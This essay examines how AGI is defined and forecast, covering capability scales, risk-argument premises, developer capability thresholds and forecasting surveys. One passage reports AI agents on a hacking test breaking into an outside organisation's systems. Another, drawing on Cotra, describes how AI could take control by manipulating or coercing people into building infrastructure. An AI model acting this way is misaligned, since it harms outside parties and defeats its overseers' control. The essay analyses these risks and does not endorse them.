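| Virtuoso | At least as good as 99 percent of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

A system counts as AGI at a given level only if it performs at that level across most cognitive tasks. AlphaGo has Virtuoso skill but counts as narrow AI because it only plays Go. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates the general systems of around 2024 as only Emerging AGI on this scale. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reports that Competent AGI is closest to what most people mean by "AGI".

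The grades are useful in forecasts because people can give a separate probability for each one. But people can still disagree about a system's grade, since the scale doesn't specify which tasks count.

The cognitive test that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026 also measures ability by degree. Testers would give a system and a large sample of adults the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of adults the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties.

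The result is a profile instead of a single score. One system might beat the median person on every faculty, while another might beat nearly everyone on nine faculties but fall below the median on memory. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical systems because several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, still lack good tests.

Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties differ from the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI score, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They treat social cognition as a faculty, whereas the AGI score spreads it across several abilities. Writing out a definition lets readers see choices like these, though it doesn't show which choice is right.

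### Can a test capture what matters?

An obvious objection to measurable definitions is that a system can do well on a test and still lack the ability people care about. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, scored 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning. It scored 0.43 percent on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Anyone who treated the older test as a measure of general reasoning would have badly overestimated the model.

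Defenders of testing can reply that a better test exposed the weakness. ARC Prize also examined 160 records of what two models did and how they reasoned, and found common types of failure. Nobody could have learned this from a definition that required only "human-level reasoning".

The objection is harder to answer for risk arguments. Planning is one of Carlsmith's three defining properties, but it accounts for only 1 point out of 100 in the AGI score. A system could therefore score 99 without being able to plan, and a dangerous planner could score much lower. Burnell and colleagues add that tests of ability leave out a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks and how well its values match people's. They recommend separate tests for these propensities and for how the system performs in the job it will do. A precise measure of ability can support the arrival premise, but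 supporting the hazard premise also requires these other tests.

Developers can also train a system for a particular test, as Chollet warned. The usual defence is to keep the questions secret. Burnell and colleagues also propose that an independent third party check the tasks and the results. Secrecy stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar questions.

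*A Definition of AGI* instead describes the tasks a system must be able to do and leaves assessors to choose the best tests available at the time. Assessors can rephrase questions to see whether a model has really learned the skill. This makes the definition harder to game but less precise, because two assessors may give the same system different scores. The paper allows for this variation and leaves readers to judge whether an assessor's scores are reasonable.

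An exact definition can't stop people from using another one later, but it makes the change easier to see. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (September 2026) criticises the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who helped write the psychometric definition, for shifting the debate to ten other requirements that he had named in a bet. Forrester thinks several of these are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Marcus may have good reasons for preferring the new list, but both lists are written down, so anyone can compare them.

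### Does a long list of premises make the risk look too small?

Each uncertain stage lowers the product of the probabilities, so a critic can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Yudkowsky's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each of the last two stages, even if he had passed the first four. Yudkowsky allows that a low overall probability might have been reasonable. But passing four stages would have been evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than expected, so Silver should have raised Trump's chances of passing the last two.

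The mistake is to multiply the probabilities that steps have on their own, instead of the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Suppose six steps all depend on whether AI is hard to control. There is a 50 percent chance that it is, in which case each step has a 90 percent chance of happening. Otherwise, each has a 10 percent chance. Every step then has a probability of 50 percent on its own, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6 percent. The correct answer is much higher:

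0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27

Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5 percent is largely a result of this problem. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50 percent, which leads to 1 in 64 for six steps and 1 in 8 for three, whatever the subject. He points out that one could also list conditions for survival. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50 percent), a fairly easy technical problem (75 percent) and a careful research culture (60 percent), its chance of survival is only 22.5 percent. (Soares made up these numbers to illustrate the method.)

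Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen, and that their probability should be tiny. His example is a person winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A good argument has as many steps as its subject requires and states any common cause as a separate premise. Splitting a premise doesn't lower the product if the probabilities are consistent. For example, a 40 percent premise might become two premises at 80 and 50 percent, which still multiply to 40 percent.

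His own figures pass this test, since the six-premise and three-premise versions both give about 5 percent. This is weak evidence, though, because he wrote the shorter version after settling on the longer one and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

The reviewers' figures give Soares some support. The superforecasters' overall estimate was about five times the product of their six probabilities, and Kokotajlo's 65 percent was well above his product of 44 percent. But these differences may have other causes, since the superforecasters' figures are medians, which need not multiply to the median overall estimate, and Kokotajlo may have counted disasters that didn't fit all six premises.

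Even if all six of Carlsmith's probabilities are right, his 5 percent estimate leaves out the risks from people misusing AI, from disasters after 2070 and from systems that seek power without having all three properties. Carlsmith originally thought power-seeking scenarios outside his premises might add a percentage point or two. In his reply to Soares, he said almost any story in which AI takes power would involve most of his premises, so he doubted that these other scenarios made up as much as half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

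## The case for dropping the term

Some people think that no definition will rescue the term AGI, and that forecasts and warnings would be clearer without it.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made the case for dropping the term in 2026. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", meaning a range of related concepts with no single one at the centre. A fuzzy word can still be useful. People can discuss love and justice, for example, as long as listeners understand roughly what a speaker means. When researchers adopted the term AGI, AI systems each did one thing, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam. Every version of AGI was so far beyond those systems that the word gave listeners roughly the same idea, whichever version they imagined.

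Toner thinks this stopped working once AI had met some definitions but not others. Serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it at least a decade away. In her example, one person uses the term to mean OpenAI's model o3 with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without people, and another a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain. She thinks the trouble began in 2022 with ChatGPT, which was below human level at most things but clearly general. People kept the term AGI and coined another, "general-purpose artificial intelligence", for systems like ChatGPT.

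Twenty years ago, the claim "AGI will exist by 2030" ruled out many possible futures under any common definition of AGI. Today, listeners can't tell whether it rules out any unless they know which definition the speaker means.

### The Bay Area from Los Angeles

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended the term in June 2026 by comparing AGI to the Bay Area as seen from Los Angeles. Travellers heading there may argue more about their destination as they get closer, but that doesn't mean it was never real.

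*Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, a post on LessWrong, draws the same conclusion as Toner from a similar comparison. People planning a holiday in New York can easily agree to buy plane tickets. Later they have to settle whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and which seats at which show. The author thinks "AGI" has lost its meaning, just as "Let's go to New York!" does for someone already in Times Square.

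Irving and Toner disagree less than they seem to. Toner accepts that the term AGI "had a good run", and it can refer to a real range of capabilities without marking a single point. Once AI systems are within that range, people need more specific terms to say which capabilities they mean.

The comparison between definitions of AGI and cities is weakest on distance. San Francisco and San Jose are about 50 miles apart and Los Angeles is more than 300 miles from either, but a traveller who reaches any of these cities can soon reach the others. If AI meets the narrow definitions of AGI decades after the broad ones, "We're nearly there" could be true for a broad definition and badly wrong for a narrow one.

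A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that, by the same reasoning, disagreement about what the second coming of Christ will look like would mean that it is near. Disagreement is evidence that something is near only if people are more likely to disagree when it is near than when it is far away. Christians have disagreed about the second coming for centuries, so their disagreement is no evidence of its date. The dispute about whether AGI has arrived, however, grew as AI improved. This is some evidence that AI has begun to meet the loosest definitions of AGI, but little evidence of how far it is from meeting the strictest.

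### What to say instead

Toner thinks people mostly use "AGI" to make one of two predictions. One is that AI will cause a sudden change in how the world works. Anyone who means this should name the milestone that would trigger the change and explain why. She offers four examples:

| Milestone | What it could trigger |
|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research and development | An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI |
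| AI as adaptable as people | Massive job losses that cannot be reversed |
| Self-sufficient AI, which no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else | AI dispensing with people |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | A radical change in how people should treat AI |

The other prediction is that AI still has a long way to go. Toner suggests expressing this as "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or "superintelligence" if the speaker wants a single word. She admits that "superintelligence" is vague too, but thinks it is still far enough away for the word to indicate a direction. One of her readers doubted this because misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing. By Toner's reasoning, the word will become less useful as AI approaches superintelligence.

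Naming a milestone makes it harder to switch definitions within a risk argument, but some of the new milestones are imprecise. "As adaptable as humans" is close to Chollet's measure of intelligence, and neither has an agreed pass mark. There is also no agreed test for consciousness. The entries in the right-hand column are predictions, and each needs its own evidence.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* recommends a similar change in research goals. It argues that researchers should pursue a variety of specific goals and include more people in choosing them. If the field needs one unifying goal, the paper proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is even vaguer than AGI, but vagueness does less harm in an aspiration than in a forecast.

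### AI that could survive without people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, turned one of these milestones into a detailed forecasting target in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). The target is "a completely self-sufficient AI population". Cotra notes that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had earlier proposed a similar definition of AGI itself.

Cotra's test applies to a set of AI systems together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them. The set is self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". She uses "indefinitely" to mean until they approach hard physical limits.

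To pass, the AI systems would first have to keep the power on by maintaining and replacing equipment. They might make their first extra copies by running more efficient software on the same chips. After that, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. As easy sources of energy and materials ran out, they would need to make scientific discoveries.

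Cotra's test requires more than ability. If AI could run every power station but people still did the physical work, the AI systems might fail the test because they might not be able to build robots fast enough once the people were gone. Cotra considers this requirement an advantage. She expects companies to automate the AI industry as soon as they can, and thinks that anyone who doesn't expect this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

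The milestone isn't strictly narrower than every definition of AGI. A self-sufficient population might fall short of HLMI because it wouldn't need to nurse people. HLMI might fail Cotra's test if people had not yet put it to work throughout the industry. But self-sufficiency is far more demanding than the definitions that AI has already met, so a forecast of it is less probable and has more content.

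In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population of AIs is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. Learning that it would happen within ten years would therefore give Cotra less than one bit of information and Lee more than 3.3 bits.

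Lee and Cotra also disagree about facts, rather than the meaning of a word. Lee expects progress on the physical side to be slow. Six years earlier, he had written about small robots that delivered lunches on a university campus and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company had since grown a lot, but its robots still hadn't spread that far. He thinks human hands are very hard to match, and that robots that break down after a week would be uneconomic. He also suspects that much of what chip-factory workers know isn't in any textbook. Cotra thinks current robots are held back more by their "brains" than their bodies. She expects AI to learn the missing skills by practice, because companies would profit from automating those jobs.

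AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon stop running too. So the probability that AI deliberately kills everyone and survives can't be higher than the probability that AI becomes self-sufficient. Someone who shares Lee's view can put the probability of that catastrophe below 10 percent for the next 20 years. A definition of AGI that AI has already met provides no such limit, because the probability of meeting it is 100 percent.

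But the self-sufficiency milestone comes too late to serve as a warning. Cotra points out that AI could take control while still relying on people for physical work, and could manipulate or force them into building the infrastructure it lacked. She says nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions, and suggests forecasting weaker milestones too. One is an AI population that needs only a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks AI could run a society through human workers a decade or more before it could do without them, but would need tens of millions of workers.

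The test can also be hard to apply. Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research, robots are common and people still do a few jobs. It would then be unclear whether anyone was irreplaceable, and nobody could find out by removing all the people.

### Is there a threshold at all?

Toner thinks some thresholds may matter a lot and that AGI is a bad name for them. In the 2025 AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of ability marks a sudden change in AI's effects. They think businesses, safety researchers and governments would have no reason to act differently if a company declared that it had built AGI, under any definition.

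"AGI is not a milestone" contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. An explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the weapon affected the war at once. AGI would have no such visible moment of success, and most of its effects would come slowly, because AI changes the economy only when people use it. Companies first have to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise themselves, and governments have to adapt their laws. Electricity and computing took decades to spread for similar reasons. People would also move to tasks that AI had not yet automated, so a system that outperformed them at most of today's valuable work might not outperform them at most of the valuable work they did later.

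Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the race between the United States and China. Knowledge of how to build AI models spreads quickly between countries, and a lead of a few months matters little if adoption takes decades. They think the country that uses AI best will gain more than the one that builds AGI first.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about catastrophe depends on separating what a system can do from the power people give it. Their example is a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which includes both proving unsolved theorems and ordering materials and directing experiments. The first is a capability, but people decide whether a system gets to do the second. They think companies have good business reasons not to use AI without oversight, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons.

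This also creates a problem for OpenAI's definition, which compares AI with people at work. An AI can't outperform a medical researcher if nobody allows it to run large experiments on patients, however capable it is. Whether AI meets the definition therefore depends partly on what society allows it to do, and people may only be able to tell in retrospect.

They concede that AI might speed up its own development without limit, which could have some sudden effects, so they want early warning systems for it. They add that AGI could come long before or long after this happens. This concession brings them close to Toner, who lists fully automated AI research as a milestone in its own right.

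### Replies on diffusion and power

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies to a longer essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor set out the same view. It accepts that they may be right about how slowly AI will spread, but argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and that a slow change can still be unlike any before it. Electricity gave people better tools, whereas AI can replace the thinking of the person using them. This difference is a reason to expect larger effects eventually, but it doesn't show that they will begin at a particular threshold.

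Cotra has a stronger answer on diffusion, although she doesn't address it to Narayanan and Kapoor. AI could become self-sufficient before it spread through hospitals and law firms, because it would only need to spread through the AI industry and its suppliers, which are eager to automate and don't face the rules that apply to many consumer businesses. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years after AI had the necessary abilities. Her estimate is a guess, and Lee's delivery robots are a reason to doubt it, but the slow spread of electricity to ordinary factories doesn't show that it's wrong.

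On power, *AI is Not Normal Technology* uses the history of chess to argue that people who can keep control may give it up if those who defer to the machine keep winning. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a person and a computer, which he said could beat the best computer alone. By around 2013, the person added nothing to the team. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that chess is unusual because it rewards speed, and that in many other areas people already perform about as well as possible. The post answers that AI also far surpassed people at predicting protein structures, which isn't mainly a matter of speed.

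Some capabilities also help a system get power that nobody gave it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of an outside organisation, the AI platform Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that people had designed the agents' test environment, and OpenAI did respond by isolating its systems more strictly. But an environment that contains one system may fail to contain a better hacker. So the choices people must make to stay in control depend on what the system can do, which is a reason to watch for certain levels of ability even if none of them is called AGI.

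### Thresholds that already trigger action

AI developers have rules that depend on what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, the company must protect it with stricter safeguards. The policy's 2026 text includes a table of capability thresholds that would call for stronger protections across the industry.

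*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies, explains their original purpose. If a company has said that training a model with a given ability is unsafe without a particular safeguard, it will try hard to have that safeguard ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. The company could not tell from a declaration of AGI which safeguard to build.

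OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

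On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra met the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model for dangerous actions during training and testing. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks, but in response to the Hugging Face incident. A named capability therefore gave OpenAI a reason to act before it was sure that Astra had that capability.

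### Thresholds seen from close up

If AGI became a bad guide because AI got close to it, the same could happen to these thresholds. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

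The wording of a threshold can be unclear too. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, which might not double the rate of progress if, for example, computing power is scarce. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In May it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger it had in mind.

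Anthropic also found it harder to say that its models were below the threshold for automating AI research. In February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that this required more subjective judgement than it would like. It judged that its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, was below it too, but "with less confidence than for any prior model", in a passage quoted in a Hacker News thread started by andsoitis. In September, however, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model was well below the company's human researchers. It was less sure whether the model could replace rare experts in developing new weapons. It also called the result of a test of harmful manipulation "inconclusive", because models had reached the top of the test's range and the targets were simulated people.

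OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a result can depend on how a test is scored. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and based each pass mark on the performance of human experts. Astra refused to answer some questions, so OpenAI also calculated scores that counted refusals as successes.

| Test | Pass mark | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as successes |
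|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge gained from hands-on work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of the four tests on its ordinary scores and three on the adjusted ones. OpenAI thought two of the tests might have become too easy to be informative and, as a precaution, treated Astra as High. OpenAI also found it difficult to set pass marks for three new tests of whether a model could help experts design a new biological threat, and relied partly on a survey of 14 experts to set them.

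The evidence on hacking was clearer but not conclusive. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in Astra's training data. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by exploiting a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore tested it on newer flaws, and experts watched it break into a well-protected browser and operating system. However, the security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on targets it considered fully hardened. Whether Astra meets the threshold depends partly on how much protection makes a system "hardened".

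Replacing "AGI" with a named capability therefore still leaves borderline cases, but it makes them easier to deal with, because people who disagree about whether Astra is Critical at hacking know which tests to run and which safeguards depend on the answer. A developer can also add the safeguards before the question is settled, as both companies did.

Persuading others is harder. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty made a weak case. It also blamed a political climate opposed to regulation and the fact that no company could put some safeguards in place alone. Its February 2026 policy therefore separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

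## How far apart the definitions fall in forecasts

The choice between a broad and a narrow definition of AGI hardly matters if AI will meet both in the same year. Forecasts are the main evidence on whether it will. The forecast dates are about three years apart for some definitions and most of a century apart for others, although much of the largest gap comes from the wording of a survey.

### Two questions with written rules

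People often cite the forecasts from two questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus as dates for AGI. Each question has more than 1,800 forecasters. Anthony (2020), a user of the site, opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed in August. The table gives the resolution criteria for both. A copy of the second question on the prediction market Manifold uses the same criteria as the original.

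| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably convince judges that it is human in a text-only Turing test, to the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask hard questions to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a set of questions from many fields of expertise |
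| Problem solving | Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one answer per problem |
| Action | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware |

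In both cases, one unified system has to pass all four tests, not a bundle of specialised programs. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question and to report its progress in the game or on the model car.

A typical college-educated person could easily do the tasks in the first question, on weakly general AI, while the tasks in the second, on general AI, need only be possible for some people. But a system could pass all four tests for general AI and still fall short of weakly general AI because it can't learn Montezuma's Revenge. General AI therefore doesn't entail weakly general AI, so the rule that a narrow claim can't be more probable than a broad claim it entails doesn't apply here. Forecasters still expect the weakly general system first.

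### The dates

In a Metaculus snapshot from the summer of 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The snapshot is undated, but it was taken after 20 June, because both questions had more comments than on that day, and probably before 23 September, because forecasters still gave a one-in-four chance that weakly general AI would exist by then. After 10 November, the median for general AI was earlier, at 15 April 2030.

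The gap between the two questions has changed a lot. The 2022 figures in this table come from a post comparing several AI forecasts, which Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Date of the forecasts | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 12 |
| January and February 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 | 3.3 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 |
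| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.7 |
| Summer 2026, after 20 June | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 |

A three-year gap is small compared with the uncertainty in each forecast. In the summer snapshot, the middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

The gap between definitions is also small compared with how far forecasters move when the definition stays the same. On 20 June, the Metaculus median for general AI was February 2033. Within about three months, it had moved to a date 27 months earlier, under unchanged rules. By late 2026, it was within two weeks of its February 2025 value, after moving to 2033 and back. Someone who compares forecasts from different months may mistake a change in forecasters' opinions for a difference between definitions.

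### The Atari game

The median forecast date for weakly general AI has hardly come closer since 2022, although AI has improved greatly. The Decoder, a news site about AI, at one point reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. In January 2025 Metaculus forecasters expected such a system in December 2026, and by June 2026 they expected it in June 2028, so the expected wait grew from 23 months to 24.

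The reason seems to be one of the four tests, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Blockchain News reported that Ethan Mollick, the business scholar who called the models of 2025 "Jagged AGI", wrote in February 2026 that it was the only test remaining. A player has to climb ladders, avoid traps and fetch keys for a long time before scoring any points, so a program that learns from its score has very little to learn from.

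Specialised programs had mastered the game years earlier. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about testing an OpenAI agent on games, describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020. GPT-3, a language model that would attempt almost any written task, came out that year, as did Agent57, a DeepMind program that beat a standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari collection. But the question requires one system that can both take an SAT and learn the game in under 100 hours of play. Agent57 couldn't take an SAT, and it needed far more than 100 hours.

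By the autumn of 2026, models may have had the ability to meet the criteria. GPT-5.5 had scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI's launch post *GPT‑6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9 percent for that model's successor. A model that can work out the rules of games it has never seen might well learn an Atari game from 1984, but a high score on a different test doesn't satisfy the criteria.

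This is a small example of the jaggedness problem. The weak question requires a system to pass every test, so its difficulty depends on the hardest one, and nobody knew in 2020 which test that would be. Most of the requirements are easy, and anyone reading the list then would have called the definition broad. The question about general AI has a similar problem. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that robotic skill is probably the limiting factor, so an AI that could do all the intellectual work a person can might exist before any system assembles the model car.

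### Do forecasters answer the rules or the title?

Readers often take these dates as forecasts of more capable AI than the rules describe. *Timelines to AGI*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, asks how long people expect "AGI or superintelligent AI" to take and first gives the Metaculus date for weakly general AI. The Decoder described the same forecast as one of "weak human-like AI". The forecast concerned a chatbot that can pass a school exam and play a video game, but a reader of either description could easily imagine a machine able to do most human work.

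The original introduction to the Metaculus question encourages readers to treat its forecasts as estimates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It cites surveys about HLMI, notes how widely the answers vary, and proposes to narrow the range by asking the community. But the question's criteria describe a different and much easier target. Narrowing the range of dates for a system that can handle the SAT and the Atari game doesn't reduce uncertainty about machines that do every task.

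It is harder to tell whether the forecasters make this mistake. Some clearly read the rules. One trader in a related Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, explained a bet on "no" by pointing to Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. The forecast date for weak AGI also moved later, which suggests that many people were watching the unmet test, since general progress in AI would have moved it earlier.

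Other evidence suggests that forecasters may overlook the criteria. Metaculus lets users list factors that could bring general AI forward or delay it. In late 2026 the top entries included funding, export controls on computer chips, a war over Taiwan and regulation, but nothing about robots or model cars, even though the model-car test was the one most likely to decide the date. This doesn't prove that people ignored the criteria, because the listed factors would affect any kind of advanced AI.

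A third Metaculus question asks how long after the creation of weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will follow. The median in the summer of 2026 was 28.1 months. Adding this to the September 2027 median for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that superintelligence will arrive before a system that can pass an exam, hold a conversation, write code and build a toy car. The forecasts could still be consistent if robotics lags far behind thinking. Or the people answering the superintelligence question may have had a more impressive "AGI" in mind than a chatbot that can take the SAT. Medians from different groups of forecasters don't add up exactly, and the third question had only 357 forecasters, so the sum shows a tension between the forecasts but not its cause.

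The general question could resolve later or earlier than the arrival of AGI. The robotics test could make it late, but *Forecasting AGI* adds that a system could pass all four tests without being able to replace remote workers. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* lets traders bet on whether the market's creator will think that the system that settles the Metaculus question deserves the name AGI. Traders gave a 76 percent chance that the creator will decide it doesn't. The market is tiny and depends on one person's opinion, so the figure mostly shows that the doubt is common.

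### A gap of 69 years

The largest gap between two definitions appears in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but of "full automation of labor" only by 2116. AI has since improved so much that neither date is a good guide to current opinion. The gap is still worth studying because the two concepts are nearly the same.

In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), HLMI requires machines to outdo human workers at every *task*, while full automation of labor requires unaided machines to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than they can. Respondents were to ignore any part of a job where being human is an advantage in itself, as it is for a juror, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

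If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task (HLMI) can also do every occupation (full automation of labor). Full automation should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, but the survey's median date for full automation is 69 years later than its median date for HLMI.

Most of the 69-year gap must come from how people reacted to the wording. A job could be said to involve more than its tasks, which would justify the later date for jobs. A surgeon, for example, has to decide what to do next and keep track of a patient over weeks, so a machine might do each step well and still do the job badly. But deciding what to do next is also a task, and HLMI requires machines to do every task. Some difference in meaning may remain, but it is hard to see how it could explain 69 years.

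Earlier surveys found the same pattern, including the 2016 survey of 352 researchers reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The order of the questions may partly explain the gap. Before estimating when machines could do all occupations, the 2023 respondents estimated when machines could do four of them: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Thinking about a surgeon may have reminded them how much a job involves, while "every task" is abstract enough to pass over quickly. If so, the later date might be the more considered one. But that date moved by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so respondents may not have had a settled view.

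Sarma and colleagues offer another explanation in the summary of their RAND review of AGI forecasts. They describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If respondents understood it that way, a long gap would be reasonable, because companies take time to adopt new machines. The survey's instructions excluded adoption, but perhaps some respondents considered it anyway, as Sarma and colleagues did.

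Surveys can also produce similar dates for different definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked AI researchers about a looser target, also abbreviated to HLMI: machines that are collectively able to do over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition leaves out the hardest tenth of tasks, drops the requirement to be cheaper, and compares machines with an ordinary worker. The median forecast was 2060, only one year earlier than the 2016 survey's median for the strict definition, although all three changes should make the date earlier.

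The comparison is rough because the 2016 and 2019 surveys had different respondents and were three years apart. But if a much easier target barely changes the date, while a change from "tasks" to "occupations" moves it by most of a century, the surveys are weak evidence of how far apart the definitions are. Forecasts for the same definition also depend on how the question is asked. Some respondents gave the probability of HLMI by a certain year, while others gave the year by which it would reach a certain probability. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such framing at ten to fifteen years.

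### The same forecasters on different definitions

Better evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The organisers asked about advanced AI under several definitions, and Hadshar's post reports the results. The forecasts of AGI and transformative AI by 2070 come from a survey after the tournament.

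| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for a system that passes four listed tests | 2060 | 2046 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

The listed tests resembled those on Metaculus: the two-hour Turing test, the questions from many fields, the programming problems and Montezuma's Revenge. In the later survey, "AGI" meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. "Transformative AI" meant a year in which world output rose more than 15 percent above its previous peak, a measurable stand-in for the usual definition.

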